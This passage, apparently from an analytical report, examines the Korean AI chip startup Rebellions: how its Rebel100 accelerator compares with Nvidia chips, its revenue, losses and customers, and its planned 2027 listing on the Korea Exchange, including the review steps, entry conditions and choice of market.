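There is little outside evidence to decide between these explanations. ServeTheHome's *Rebellions REBEL Quad UCIe and 144GB HBM3E Accelerator at Hot Chips 2025* describes the chip running Llama 3.3 70B live at Hot Chips, another chip conference, which shows that it works but says little about its speed. "Independent benchmarks remain thin", according to the chip analyst Peddie, in *Rebellions' Rebel100 NPU*, who nonetheless finds the design credible. (Peddie describes the 3.2 as an advantage over the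 H100, an older Nvidia chip with slower memory. Rebellions' data sheet has the H200.)

### Against Nvidia's current chips

The H200 went on sale in 2024, and by late 2026 it is no longer the leading chip. Nvidia has since sold its Blackwell generation, which includes the B200 and B300. It scheduled the next generation, Rubin, for the second half of 2026, when the Rebel100 was also due to ship. The table compares the chips using the companies' own ratings.

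| | Rebel100 | Nvidia H200 | Nvidia B200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP8 calculations per second | 2,048 trillion | About 1,980 trillion | About 4,500 trillion |
| Memory | 144 GB | 141 GB | 180 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 4.8 TB/s | 4.8 TB/s | 8 TB/s |
| Maximum power | 600 W | 700 W | 1,000 W |
| Bandwidth per watt | 8.0 GB/s | 6.9 GB/s | 8.0 GB/s |

Rebellions has advertised "Blackwell-grade performance" for the Rebel100, but its own ratings don't support that when one Rebel100 is compared with one B200. The B200 has two-thirds more bandwidth and more than twice the computing speed. The Rebel100 looks much more like an H200 that uses somewhat less power.

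On paper, the Rebel100 also loses its energy advantage over the B200. The two chips have the same bandwidth per watt, and the B200 does about a third more FP8 calculations per watt. Rebellions does a little better when whole systems are compared. Nvidia's eight-chip DGX B200 server draws up to 14.3 kilowatts, about 1.8 per chip, while Rebellions' rack draws 0.875 per card. On that basis, the Rebel100 has over 20 percent more bandwidth per watt and slightly less computing speed per watt. Park told Hertz that Rebellions is aiming to be two to three times better, "not by 20 or 30 percent". Almost all of that improvement would have to come from using its hardware more fully than Nvidia's customers use theirs.

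A standard test such as MLPerf could show whether it does. The software company Red Hat reported MLPerf 6.0 results for the H200, B200 and B300 on models including OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B. Rebellions used MLPerf for ATOM but cites no MLPerf result in its Rebel100 brochures. Entering the Rebel100 in a future round would be more useful to investors than further comparisons with the H200.

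Nvidia has also weakened the argument that its products are training chips that customers happen to use for inference. Cafetech reported in *La volte-face de Nvidia sur l'inférence* that Nvidia unveiled Groq 3 at its GTC conference, its first chip made specifically for inference, which works alongside its latest GPUs. Dina puts the price of Nvidia's license for Groq's technology at $20 billion. Groq's designs favor quick answers over capacity, so the new chip doesn't compete directly with the Rebel100, but customers can now buy both kinds of hardware from Nvidia.

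Cooling is a more practical advantage. Rebellions' racks need only air cooling, while Nvidia's largest Blackwell racks draw more than 100 kilowatts and need liquid cooling. An operator could install Rebellions' system in an existing building without new plumbing, which would save some customers money. But a Rebellions rack still needs 28 kilowatts, more than many older data centers can supply to one rack, and Nvidia's partners also sell air-cooled servers.

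### Tokens per second, per dollar, per watt

Taken literally, the measure that Park gave Gordon, which divides tokens per second by both dollars and watts, is flawed. Suppose one card produces 1,000 tokens per second, costs $10,000 and draws 500 watts. Two cards produce twice the tokens for twice the money and power, so the pair scores half as much as the single card, although the chip is the same. A small, slow chip can therefore beat a large one without being cheaper to run. Park may just mean that Rebellions wants to do well on tokens per dollar and on tokens per watt, which are both sensible measures.

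He gave Hertz a better version, the dollar cost of generating a thousand tokens. To calculate it, a buyer would add a year's share of the purchase price to a year's running costs and divide by the number of tokens produced that year, in thousands. Buyers can't do this for the Rebel100 from the published figures, because Rebellions' data sheet and rack brochures omit the price, the total throughput at a stated batch size and response time, and the average power the system draws while delivering that throughput.

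The price is the most serious gap. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, 875 watts of continuous use costs about $770 a year, excluding the building's cooling. Suppose, for illustration, that a card and its share of the server cost $20,000 and last four years, or $5,000 a year. Halving the electricity would cut the total by about 7 percent, while halving the purchase price would cut it by 43 percent. So a chip that produces clearly more tokens per watt than its rivals could still cost more overall if Rebellions has to charge more for each unit of performance.

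Power efficiency matters more when a data center can't get more power. The Japanese AI infrastructure company ai&, a Rebellions customer, is aiming for 40 megawatts of capacity by the end of 2027, according to *리벨리온, 日 ai&와 맞손…도쿄 데이터센터에 '리벨랙' 100대 이상 공급 추진* (Kwon, 2026). Once an operator reaches a limit like that, 20 percent more tokens per watt gives it 20 percent more tokens to sell, which may justify a higher price for the chip.

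### Moving from Nvidia's software

A cheaper chip is useless to a customer if it can't run the customer's programs. Developers have spent years writing code for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, which doesn't run on Rebellions' chips. Rebellions tries to avoid this problem by supporting the open-source tools that developers use on top of CUDA. A developer typically describes a model in PyTorch and serves it to users with vLLM, which batches requests and manages their caches. Rebellions' compiler translates the model into instructions for its chips, so in principle the developer can leave most of the code unchanged.

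How well this works depends on the customer. A company that serves a popular open model through vLLM may have little to change. Kwon reports that ai& already uses this kind of open-source software and that its first system should run on the day of delivery, though this was a prediction made before installation. A company with its own CUDA code would have to rewrite it, and one with an unusual model might have to wait for Rebellions' compiler to support it. Red Hat also offers its OpenShift AI platform on Rebellions' chips, which should appeal to large businesses that want a familiar supplier to support their software.

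Park told Hertz that relying on open tools sacrifices "maybe 5 to 10 percent of performance" but that he thinks it is worth it. This seems right for a newcomer, since few customers would learn a new proprietary system to try an unproven chip. But open tools also make it easy for customers to leave. If Rebellions' chip can replace Nvidia's under vLLM, so can one from FuriosaAI or AMD. Park accepts that inference is becoming a commodity and says the company's protection is its efficiency, so its case depends even more on figures that nobody outside the company has confirmed.

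Good software can also matter more than a newer chip. In the MLPerf round that Red Hat described, its best B200 entry on Qwen3-VL, a model that handles images and text, beat the best entry on the newer B300 by 50 percent in one scenario. Rebellions could gain or lose that much through its own software, which is the best argument for its 2026 acquisition.

On 30 June 2026 Rebellions announced that it had bought SqueezeBits, a Korean startup that makes AI models smaller and faster to run. It was Rebellions' first acquisition, and Wowtale (2026) reported that Rebellions did not disclose the price. SqueezeBits had been profitable for two years in a row, had worked with Intel and Nvidia, and had been developing compression software for Rebellions' chips since 2024.

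Compression raises the maximum decoding speed. If SqueezeBits' engineers can store the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model in half a byte each, the chip reads 35 gigabytes per token instead of 70, and the maximum speed for one user doubles to about 137 tokens per second. This also frees memory for more users. Rounding the weights so coarsely can make the model's answers worse, and much of the skill lies in finding which weights can be rounded this way without doing so.

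Nvidia also has an advantage in 4-bit calculation. Its Blackwell chips can calculate directly with 4-bit numbers at about twice their FP8 speed. Rebellions' 2024 brief listed a 4-bit format at the same speed as FP8, but the current data sheet lists only FP8 and FP16. The Rebel100 could still store weights in 4 bits and expand them before use, which would speed up decoding but not prefill.

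## Customers, revenue and losses

Rebellions tripled its revenue in 2025 to 32 billion won (about $22 million), but its operating loss grew by 38 percent. The 2024 and 2025 figures below come from company filings that NewsTomato examined, and 박 gives the same 2025 revenue.

| Billion won | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 2.7 (Rebellions), 5.6 (Sapeon) | 10.3 | 32.0 |
| Research and development | – | 81.7 | 119.8 |
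| Operating loss | About 26 (Sapeon only) | 87.2 | 120.5 |
| Net loss | – | – | 206.9 |

Some of the growth may come from the merger with Sapeon, which had sold twice as much as Rebellions in 2023. The merger closed in December 2024, so that year's revenue may include only a few weeks of Sapeon's sales. A safer comparison starts from the two companies' combined revenue of 8.3 billion won in 2023, which almost quadrupled in two years. Rebellions sells far more than its Korean rivals. 박 puts FuriosaAI's 2025 revenue at 5.7 billion won and DeepX's at 3.3 billion.

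Research and development accounts for nearly all of the operating loss. If Rebellions counted all its 2025 research spending as a cost that year, its other costs, including manufacturing, sales and administration, came to about 32.7 billion won, only slightly more than its revenue. That is encouraging, but Rebellions has to keep spending on research to design new chips. If it kept half of each sale after paying for manufacturing, it would need about 240 billion won of sales a year, 7.5 times its 2025 revenue, just to cover research at the 2025 level.

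The net loss exceeds the operating loss by 86.4 billion won, of which 69.9 billion is the paper loss on the preferred shares' conversion rights. NewsTomato doesn't break down the other 16.5 billion. Interest on the preferred shares is a likely explanation, because international accounting standards can treat such shares partly as debt.

More of these paper losses may follow. NewsTomato connects the 2025 charge with the valuation of 3.4 trillion won, but investors paid that price only in March 2026. If the appraisers used a lower value at the end of 2025, the rest of the increase will appear as a loss in the 2026 accounts. The net loss could therefore grow even if the business improves, so the operating loss is a better measure of how the business is doing.

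For 2026 itself there is only indirect evidence. A Rebellions spokesperson told NewsTomato in June that it was hard to predict when operating profit would appear. However, the SK group's holding company reports the book value of the group's stake every quarter. According to SK Inc.'s *Notes to the interim condensed consolidated financial statements*, that value fell by 18.1 billion won in the first three months of 2026, to 169.3 billion. SK Inc. gives its ownership as 35.1 percent, so if the whole fall reflects Rebellions' losses, the startup lost about 52 billion won in the quarter. Subtracting the 3.5 billion that SK Telecom wrote off in routine amortization brings the estimate down to about 42 billion. The quarterly average in 2025 was 52 billion, so Rebellions was probably losing money at a similar or slightly slower rate. (SK Inc. puts its voting rights below 20 percent, in line with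 the estimate of 17 to 18 percent for the SK companies' stake. The 35.1 percent probably leaves out the preferred shares.)

Neither NewsTomato nor 박 gives Rebellions' cash balance. The 640 billion won from the March round would cover more than five years of operating losses at the 2025 rate. But mass production will use cash much faster, and a big order would drain it at first, because Rebellions has to pay for chips and memory months before its customers pay for finished systems. The audited accounts should include the balance, and the cash flow statement will show how quickly Rebellions is spending it.

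### Who is buying

Rebellions' announcements mix working installations with agreements that commit nobody to buy anything. The table separates them.

| Customer or partner | Product | Status | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | ATOM-Max | Delivered, and in commercial use since December 2025 | About 14 million tasks a day; number of cards undisclosed |
| SK Telecom | Rebel100 | Under negotiation in August 2026, with delivery expected in October | Price and volume undecided |
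| ai&, Tokyo | RebelRack | Supply partnership announced in September 2026 | First batch undisclosed; plan for 100 or more racks |
| KB Financial | Undisclosed | Cooperation announced in May 2026 | Undisclosed |
| Public CCTV project | Undisclosed | Installation reported in August 2026 | Undisclosed |
| KT | Unknown | No dated order or delivery public | Unknown |
| Liner | Combined AI agents and chips | Sales partnership, August 2026 | No order |
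| Nvidia and SK Telecom | Combined GPU and NPU system | Memorandum, November 2026 | No order |

SK Telecom's use of the ATOM-Max is the best-documented case. *리벨리온 AI칩, SKT 서비스 4곳에 확대…하루 1400만건 처리* (권, 2026) describes four services that run on Rebellions' chips. The services summarize phone calls, turn text into speech, organize and search customer service conversations, and detect scam messages. Together they process more than 4 billion tokens a day.

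Four billion tokens a day may not require much hardware. It averages about 46,000 tokens per second, which 46 cards running constantly could handle if each processed 1,000 per second (an assumption, since the real rate depends on the models). SK Telecom would need more cards than that to cover peak hours and breakdowns. The usage figures are therefore much better evidence that the chips work reliably than that SK Telecom has bought many of them.

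The Rebel100 deal with SK Telecom matters more for future revenue, but its price and the number of chips were still unsettled in August. SK Telecom had a limited budget and couldn't settle the number until it knew the price, according to *리벨리온, SK텔레콤에 K-NPU '리벨' 칩 공급..."물량은 미정* (전, 2026). If the budget is fixed, Rebellions will get about the same revenue at any price, but a lower price would mean supplying more chips at a thinner margin.

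The Tokyo agreement could be larger than everything Rebellions has sold so far. At an illustrative price of $20,000 per card, including its share of the server, the 3,200 cards in 100 RebelRacks would bring in $64 million, or about 93 billion won, nearly three times the company's 2025 revenue. But 100 racks is ai&'s target. Kwon reports that ai& will start with a first batch, which could also grow as its data centers expand, and gives no contract value or delivery date.

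The customer, ai&, seems able to pay. Kwon reports that it has secured more than $2 billion for infrastructure and plans to have five sites running by the end of 2026. A hundred racks would draw at most 2.8 megawatts, or 7 percent of ai&'s 40-megawatt target. This leaves plenty of room for further orders, but it also means ai& can try Rebellions' chips, which it plans to install alongside GPUs, without depending on them.

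There is little evidence about the other Korean customers. In its headlines, ZDNet Korea described the KB Financial project as cooperation on AI infrastructure and a first use of Korean NPUs, and the CCTV project as the first conversion of a public camera system to Korean NPUs. First projects are good publicity but are often small. KT's status as a customer is less clear, since none of the 2026 deals in the table is a KT purchase.

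이데일리 reported that Rebellions and Liner, a Korean startup that makes AI agents, will offer their products together to Korean public bodies and companies. Rebellions will earn money from this only when a customer places an order.

### From a test to recorded revenue

Rebellions can't record revenue when a customer tests a chip or signs a memorandum. Under the accounting standards it now uses, it records a sale of hardware when the customer takes control of it. This usually happens at delivery, but if the contract makes the sale conditional on an acceptance test, Rebellions may have to wait until the system passes. A large sale typically goes like this:

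1. The customer runs one of its own models on a sample system.
2. Its engineers test speed, reliability and software under realistic conditions.
3. The two sides agree on a price and a volume, and the customer places an order.
4. Rebellions orders the chips from Samsung, which takes months to make and package them, unless it has already built up stock.
5. Rebellions delivers the system, the customer accepts it, and the sale becomes revenue.
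6. The customer moves a live service onto the chips and, if that goes well, orders more.

Adoption can be slow even with a friendly customer such as SK Telecom. In July 2026 Rebellions' servers ran an SK Telecom model with 500 billion parameters in a technical demonstration, according to 이데일리's *리벨리온, 국산 NPU로 SKT 500B AI 모델 구동 성공…“AI 인프라 효율성 입증* (2026). SK Telecom had also planned to test the Rebel100 internally that month, but 전 reports that Rebellions had raised the product's specifications and needed longer than expected to tune the servers. SK Telecom intended to finish its tests after the October delivery and move services onto the chip in stages during 2027.

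SK Telecom had good reason to be careful. According to 전, it had put the ATOM-Max into service without proper testing, partly because of an internal reorganization, and had problems. It evidently solved enough of them to expand from one service to four between June and September 2026. But a customer with this experience will test the next chip more thoroughly, which delays the large repeat orders that Rebellions needs.

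The delay hurts Rebellions because chips go out of date. Rebellions began mass-producing ATOM in 2024, and SK Telecom first used the larger ATOM-Max in a live service in December 2025. If the Rebel100 takes as long to reach wide use, it will compete with at least one more generation of Nvidia chips. Customers that want Rebellions' next chip will also have to repeat much of the testing.

### Has the Rebel100 shipped?

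Rebellions planned to begin shipping the Rebel100 in the second half of 2026. As of early December, no commercial delivery has been publicly confirmed, either to SK Telecom in October or to ai&. This is weak evidence of a delay, since customers don't always announce deliveries and a small first batch could easily have shipped without publicity.

Park's remarks in November suggest that large shipments had not started. At a press session on 9 November, Park said that Rebellions had spent a long time on trials with SK Telecom and the science ministry and now had to work out how to expand, according to iNews24's transcript. The same day, SK Telecom presented its planned system with Nvidia as a way to verify that Korean AI chips are commercially viable, according to 정. Rebellions would probably have mentioned it if thousands of its new chips were already in customers' data centers. Most likely,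 it has shipped few or no Rebel100s for commercial use and will deliver them in volume in 2027.

A delay of a few weeks in delivering chips to SK Telecom could make a large difference to Rebellions' 2026 accounts. If SK Telecom received and accepted the chips by 31 December, the sale counts toward 2026 revenue, which investors should see before a listing in the second quarter. If delivery slipped to January, they may have to judge Rebellions mainly on sales of its older chips. 박 reports that the company wants to strengthen its results with Rebel100 production and deliveries before it lists, so a late start would weaken that plan even if every customer eventually bought.

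### Shareholders and the state as customers

Rebellions' known customers are mostly its shareholders or public bodies. SK Telecom and KT both own stakes. KB Financial is the parent of KB Securities, which invested early and is now a lead manager of the listing. The CCTV project is a public-sector project, and the state is also a shareholder. Of the hardware buyers in the table, only ai& has no known tie to Rebellions' owners or the Korean government.

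Neither NewsTomato nor 박 breaks the 32 billion won in revenue down by buyer, so these customers' share is unknown. It could well be more than half. SK Telecom is the only customer with a documented large installation, and the Tokyo agreement came too late to affect 2025 revenue.

There is a good case for not worrying yet that SK Telecom is both a shareholder and a customer. Someone has to be the first to run an unproven chip at scale, and a shareholder has more reason than other buyers to tolerate early problems. SK Telecom's services also have real users, who would notice if calls went unsummarized or scam messages got through. In some ways the company has behaved like a normal customer, since it has a budget, insists on testing, and still uses GPUs for the jobs that need them. Other buyers can learn a lot from such an installation even if its operator owns shares in the chipmaker.

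But SK Telecom also gains from Rebellions' revenue in a way that a normal customer doesn't. The SK companies own an estimated 17 to 18 percent of Rebellions, so if stock market investors value the startup at more than about six times its sales, each extra won that SK Telecom spends could add more than a won to the value of the group's stake. Investors may discount such sales, of course, and SK Telecom does get useful chips for its money. Still, people in the industry have made the connection. 전 reports that they expect a sizable Rebel100 order partly because Rebellions is preparing its IPO and SK Telecom is its second-largest shareholder. (The other reason they give is that the chip performed better than SK Telecom had expected.)

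Public-sector demand has a similar weakness. A ministry that wants a Korean chip industry may pay for a trial even if Nvidia's chips could do the same work for less. Such trials can lead to commercial orders, but they can also stop when the budget or the government changes.

So far, the evidence supports the claim that Rebellions' older chips work in demanding services. There is much less evidence on whether independent customers will choose the Rebel100 at a price that earns Rebellions a profit. The Tokyo agreement is the best test of that, and it will become convincing when ai& takes delivery of the first batch and pays for a second.

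In the meantime, the audited accounts should show sales to SK Telecom in the related-party note. International standards require companies to disclose related-party transactions, and SK Inc. treats Rebellions as an associate, meaning a company over which it has significant influence. Sales to KT or KB Financial may not appear, because a small shareholder doesn't automatically count as a related party. The registration statement would need to name the main customers and give each one's share of revenue, along with the split between Korean and foreign sales.

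Prices and repeat orders would show more than those percentages. If SK Telecom pays about as much per card as ai& does for a similar volume and level of support, its purchases probably reflect commercial demand. If it pays much more, or if its orders cluster just before the listing while the cards go unused, investors should count those sales as shareholder support. Rebellions could also publish its order backlog, separating binding orders from plans. For Tokyo, that would show how many of the 100 racks ai& has promised to buy.

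## Choosing a Korean market and passing the exchange's review

The Korea Exchange will examine Rebellions' sales in a preliminary review before the company lists. The review covers a company's customers, its dealings with its own shareholders and whether it is likely to stay in business. The procedure is much the same on Kospi and Kosdaq. Their entry conditions differ, but a company valued at trillions of won should meet either set, so the choice depends mostly on what each market offers.

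### The steps and their time limits

The exchange (한국거래소) publishes a listing guide for each market. *2025 유가증권시장 상장심사 가이드북* (2025) covers Kospi, and *코스닥 상장심사 이해와 실무* (2026) covers Kosdaq. The table combines information from both guides.

| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Appoint a lead manager | The manager reports the contract to the securities industry's association within 5 business days |
| Ask the regulator to assign an auditor | Three months before the financial year ends (30 September 2026 for the 2026 accounts) |
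| Obtain a technology evaluation (Kosdaq's technology route only) | The result must be no more than six months old at the application |
| Send the exchange a filing plan (Kosdaq) | 30 September for an application in November or December, 30 November for January or February, 31 January for March or April |
| Apply for the preliminary review | The exchange decides within 45 business days, but can take longer |
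| File the securities registration statement | It takes effect after 15 business days |
| Collect bids, set the price and take subscriptions | Subscriptions usually last two days |
| Apply for the listing itself | By the day investors pay; trading usually starts 6 to 14 days after subscriptions |

A company preparing to list must use an independent auditor that the regulator assigns for a particular year, rather than its own. Rebellions' 2026 accounts should become final around March 2027, so a listing after that needs an assigned auditor's report on them. The Kosdaq guide describes a company that passed the exchange's review but failed to list because its new accounts became final before it listed and no assigned auditor had checked them. The deadline to apply for an auditor was 30 September, and Rebellions has not said publicly whether it applied in time. Its managers are unlikely to have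 overlooked this, but if they did, a June listing is almost certainly impossible.

The filing plan exists because applicants may face an accounting inspection. Every two months the exchange sends the regulator a list of companies that intend to apply, and the accountants' institute picks some at random for inspection. If the inspection is unfinished when the exchange reaches its decision, the exchange advises the company to wait for the result before filing its registration statement, a possible delay that Rebellions can't control.

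Exchange staff go through the documents and question managers, and they usually visit the company and meet the chief executive. A committee that includes legal and accounting experts then votes on the application. On Kosdaq, a rejected company has seven days to object, and the exchange must convene a higher committee within 15 days of the objection. The company can't appeal a second time, though it can fix the problems and apply again.

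An application to list on Kospi is public from the start. The exchange announces it in a press release and on its website, and tracks the review on its disclosure site, KIND. The exchange had announced no application from Rebellions by early December, which is good evidence that the company had not yet applied there.

Under the Kospi rules, approval also lapses if the company doesn't apply for the listing itself within six months, unless the exchange grants an extension. The exchange can withdraw approval after a change of largest shareholder, a merger, a serious lawsuit or a sale of new shares to a chosen investor before the listing. This would complicate any deal with Nvidia. If Nvidia wanted to buy new Rebellions shares, the two companies would do better to settle the purchase before Rebellions applies for the review than during it.

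After approval, the Financial Supervisory Service examines the registration statement and can demand corrections. A corrected statement restarts the 15-business-day wait, except when the company is only adding the final price. (The Kosdaq guide gives the wait as 15 days without specifying business days. The longer reading is safer for planning.)

### Working back from 30 June 2027

Park's target is the first half of 2027, which ends on Wednesday, 30 June. The table shows the latest dates that would meet it if nothing went wrong. It allows two weeks between the start of subscriptions and the first trade, seven business days for bids and pricing, and ten business days for completing the registration statement after approval. The last two periods are assumptions, and the count leaves out Korean public holidays.

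| Step | Latest date |
|---|---|
| Trading begins | 30 June 2027 |
| Subscriptions open | 16 June |
| Institutional investors begin bidding | 7 June |
| Rebellions files its registration statement | 14 May |
| The exchange approves the application | 28 April |
| Rebellions applies for review | 23 February |

This agrees with the Kospi guide, which says listing usually takes about four months from application. But a 23 February deadline allows no time for delays. A single demand for corrections could add 15 business days, which would move the deadline to 29 January. At Lablup's pace, the deadline would be about 15 January.

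Lablup's experience also suggests that delays can arise after the exchange's review. The exchange took only slightly longer than the nominal limit to approve the company, but 이투데이 listed its debut for about three months after approval. Corrections or a wait for better market conditions can add weeks at that stage.

Rebellions therefore needs to apply by around the end of January, and late February would work only if every stage runs smoothly. The company's own plan leaves more time. 박 reported in July that Rebellions intended to apply for the preliminary review by the end of 2026, and four months from then would be the end of April. The listing could still be on time if Rebellions misses its year-end target by a few weeks, but if it has not applied by March, it probably can't list in the first half.

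On Kosdaq, the filing plan could settle sooner whether Rebellions can begin trading by the end of June. The company needed to submit a plan by 30 September to apply in December, or by 30 November to apply in January or February. If it missed both dates, it could not apply until March and, on the timetable above, would begin trading about a week into July. No filing plan from Rebellions is public.

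An application in January or February would rely at first on the audited 2025 accounts and a reviewed half-year report for 2026. Rebellions would add the full 2026 accounts once they were final, and the exchange would check the entry conditions again. The reviewers would then see whether the Rebel100 had produced any revenue by December.

Kospi also has a fast track, which cuts the review to 20 business days and waives the examination of whether the business can last. Among other things, it requires at least 700 billion won of sales in the latest year, and Rebellions had less than 5 percent of that in 2025. Kosdaq allows 30 business days for reviewing large companies that it considers financially strong, but Rebellions is unlikely to qualify because of its losses.

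### Entry conditions for a loss-making company

Rebellions can't qualify for a listing on its financial results. According to Baker McKenzie's *Quick Summary*, Kospi's sales-and-profit test requires 100 billion won of sales in the latest year, an average of 70 billion over three years, and a profit. Rebellions fell far short of this in 2025, but companies need to meet only one of several tests. Since 2021, Kospi has also admitted companies on market value alone if they are worth at least 1 trillion won. Kosdaq has a similar test with a much lower threshold.

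| | Kospi | Kosdaq, ordinary route | Kosdaq, technology route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market value that is enough without profits | 1 trillion won | 100 billion won | 9 billion won |
| Rebellions' March value as a multiple | 3.4 | 34 | About 380 |
| Outside technology evaluation | No | No | Yes |
| Normal limit for the review | 45 business days | 45 business days | 45 business days |

For these tests, market value means the offer price multiplied by the number of shares listed. On Kosdaq, reviewers first use the bottom of the proposed price range, then check again with the final price. Kospi's higher threshold is not a serious obstacle, because Rebellions could list at 70 percent below its March valuation and still meet it.

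Kospi also requires three years in business and 30 billion won of equity, and these conditions could matter more. Rebellions is old enough, but it records the conversion rights on its preferred shares as a liability, which reduces its equity. Converting the shares before applying would solve this. Kosdaq dropped its requirements on age, size and depleted capital in 2018.

A Kosdaq rule change that followed a January 2025 reform plan also lets companies exclude some paper losses on financial liabilities from the profit test. This doesn't help Rebellions, which would still have an operating loss.

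The public must also hold enough of the shares. Kosdaq lets companies meet this rule in several ways, all of which require at least 500 small shareholders. One way for a company of Rebellions' size is to offer at least 10 percent of its shares, and no fewer than 5 million. At the March valuation, 10 percent is worth about 340 billion won.

The harder part is the qualitative review. Both guides cover sources of sales, finances, internal controls and transactions with related parties, so SK Telecom's role as both shareholder and customer will almost certainly come up. For Kospi, the criteria for whether a business can last also include whether the company has calculated its market value reasonably, so Rebellions would have to defend its valuation to the exchange before investors. 전 quotes an industry source who says that the authorities have become more conservative about listings and that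 Rebellions is being careful as a result.

### The technology-based listing

On Kosdaq's technology-based route, two outside agencies normally grade the company, and it needs at least an A from one and a BBB from the other. The agencies judge how mature the technology is, how hard it is to copy and how strong the engineering team is. They also assess the market, including whether the company has found buyers and can manufacture reliably.

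The route is mainly for small and medium-sized companies, which must have total assets below 500 billion won. Rebellions has probably outgrown that limit, since it raised 640 billion won in March alone. But a larger company can use the route if its sales have grown by an average of at least 20 percent over the last two years. Rebellions' sales grew by about 211 percent in 2025, so even with no sales in 2026, its two-year average would be about 55 percent.

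A company worth at least 500 billion won needs only one evaluation instead of two, with a grade of A. The same rule covers smaller companies whose technology the government classes as nationally strategic, if they are worth at least 100 billion won and have raised enough venture capital. Foreign companies worth 1 trillion won can list without an evaluation, but this exemption doesn't apply to Rebellions because it is Korean.

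Rebellions can avoid outside evaluation by using Kosdaq's ordinary route, for which its market value already qualifies it. Lablup took that route, according to 이데일리. The technology route has traditionally given companies temporary relief from some of the tests for staying listed. A good grade in the evaluation could also reassure investors who can't judge a chip themselves, though it doesn't replace a published benchmark.

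The evaluation also takes time, so it would have to be under way already or start very soon for Rebellions to get its grade and apply by the end of January.

The exchange is changing how these evaluations work. *거래소, 기술특례상장 평가모델 개편⋯내년 2분기부터 운영* (임, 2026) covers a briefing the exchange held on 19 October. The exchange planned to settle the changes by the end of November, amend its guidelines by December and start using the new system in the second quarter of 2027. It will add criteria for industries such as space, robotics and cybersecurity, remove overlapping or uninformative measures, and tighten the evaluators' internal controls. Lee Ji-soo of the accounting firm Samil PwC said that under the revised criteria, evaluators will look more closely at whether a company can keep growing and generate sales.

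These changes shouldn't affect a listing in the first half of 2027, because Rebellions would need to be evaluated before they take effect. If it postponed its application to the summer, it would face the new criteria, which might help if the Rebel100 was selling well by then but make the evaluation harder if deliveries were still small.

Kosdaq's revised delisting rules hardly matter to Rebellions. The Financial Services Commission approved stricter rules for both markets in May 2026, and the exchange softened Kosdaq's on 30 November. Companies worth less than 20 billion won will be at risk of delisting from January 2027, and the threshold will rise to 30 billion won in January 2028 (성, 2026, *코스닥 상폐 위기 100여개사 구제 전망…중기부, 기술특례상장 보완책도 검토*). A company with a pre-tax profit of at least 1 billion won is now exempt, and others have up to 360 days to recover instead of 90. Rebellions makes no profit,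 but its March valuation is more than 100 times the higher threshold.

Kosdaq also sets a minimum for sales, which rises to 5 billion won in 2027, according to Asia Business Daily's *Korea Exchange Completes Revision of Enforcement Rules for Customized Technology Special Listing* (2026). Rebellions' 2025 sales were more than six times that.

The only rule that might affect a company like Rebellions is a new half-year check, described by Digital Today, for companies whose losses have wiped out their capital. Rebellions' conversion liabilities could bring it closer to that point on paper, but only until the preferred shares convert.

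### From Kospi toward Kosdaq

As of 28 July 2026, Rebellions still planned to list on Kospi, according to 박. In an interview published on 23 July, Park had also spoken of listing on Nasdaq to compete with the world's leading companies (Kim, 2026, *Japanese Firm Sohbank Sets Sights on Domestic NPU Company*). On 17 September, 매일경제 (Maeil Business) reported that Rebellions was leaning toward Kosdaq after encouragement from the exchange. Rebellions had not publicly confirmed a final choice by early December.

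The report is plausible because the exchange has a strong reason to want Rebellions on Kosdaq. In 2025, 109 companies listed there and raised 2.5 trillion won, an average of about 23 billion each. A 340 billion won offering by Rebellions would equal about 14 percent of that year's total. In December 2025 the Financial Services Commission announced measures to restore confidence in Kosdaq and make it more suitable for innovative companies. Some of Kosdaq's best-known companies, including the internet companies Naver and Kakao, have moved to Kospi. Listing a leading AI chip company would help show that Kosdaq can still attract large listings.

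The timing fits too, though it could be a coincidence. The September report came about two weeks before the deadline for filing plans for Kosdaq applications in November or December. A company aiming to apply by year-end would have had to decide around the time of the report.

Rebellions would be much more prominent on Kosdaq than on Kospi. In June 2025, Kosdaq's 1,796 listed issues had an average value of about 225 billion won, so Rebellions at its March valuation would be worth 15 times the average. Kospi was worth six times as much as Kosdaq then and has more than doubled since. Samsung Electronics and SK Hynix dominate Kospi, and Rebellions would be a small stock beside them.

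Large institutional investors are easier to find on Kospi, and Park has said that the company's investors prefer it. Kospi companies can also join the KOSPI 200, the index on which Korea's main stock futures and options are based. The Korea Exchange says companies in the index get more attention from foreign investors. That attention would help a company that wants to sell depositary receipts in the United States, but Rebellions would first have to grow large enough to join the index.

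Shares change hands more often on Kosdaq than on Kospi. In the first half of 2025, shares worth about 1.7 percent of Kosdaq's total value traded each day, against 0.4 percent on Kospi. This makes it easier for early investors to sell, but prices can also move sharply on rumors. The share price of a company whose revenue depends on a few large orders could be very volatile there.

The lock-up rules also matter to buyers. The largest shareholder and related parties must keep their shares for six months after an ordinary Kosdaq listing and for a year after a technology-based one. People who bought new shares from the company in the year before the application normally face the same restriction. Venture funds and professional investors are exempt from it if they have held their shares since the company issued them. These two groups face only a one-month lock-up, which applies if they have held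 the shares for less than two years and covers at most 10 percent of the company's capital for each group.

This could affect the March investors, who own about 19 percent of Rebellions. If the National Growth Fund and Mirae's funds count as professional or venture investors, as seems likely, they could be free to sell within about a month of a Kosdaq listing. A longer lock-up would require an agreement with the company and its lead managers. How soon these investors can sell matters more to new shareholders than which market Rebellions chooses.

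Kospi suits Rebellions' plan to reach foreign investors, but the company would be more prominent on Kosdaq, and the exchange apparently wants it there. A company can also start on Kosdaq and move to Kospi later, as Naver and Kakao did. Choosing Kosdaq would be a bad sign only if Rebellions expected trouble in the Kospi review, and nothing public suggests that. The technology route would even benefit new shareholders, because it would bar the largest shareholder and related parties from selling for twice as long.

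### The lead managers and the Dinotitia case

Samsung Securities is the lead manager for the Korean listing, according to 전, and KB Securities is a joint manager. JP Morgan is the third known bank.

KB took over in August 2026 from Korea Investment & Securities, which early that year had also become lead manager for Dinotitia (also spelled Dnotitia or Dinotisia), a company founded by a former chief technology officer of Sapeon. A lead manager sees a client's technology, accounts and business plans, so Korea Investment would have had confidential information from both sides of a legal dispute. An industry source said concern within Rebellions about the legal risk was the main reason for the change.

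The dispute is about technology that belonged to Sapeon before it merged with Rebellions. Prosecutors accuse Dinotitia's founder and two colleagues of taking chip designs and source code while they worked at Sapeon, and value the technology at 28 billion won. The charges include violations of Korea's law on protecting industrial technology. The trial was under way in mid-August. 전's account does not include a response from the defendants.

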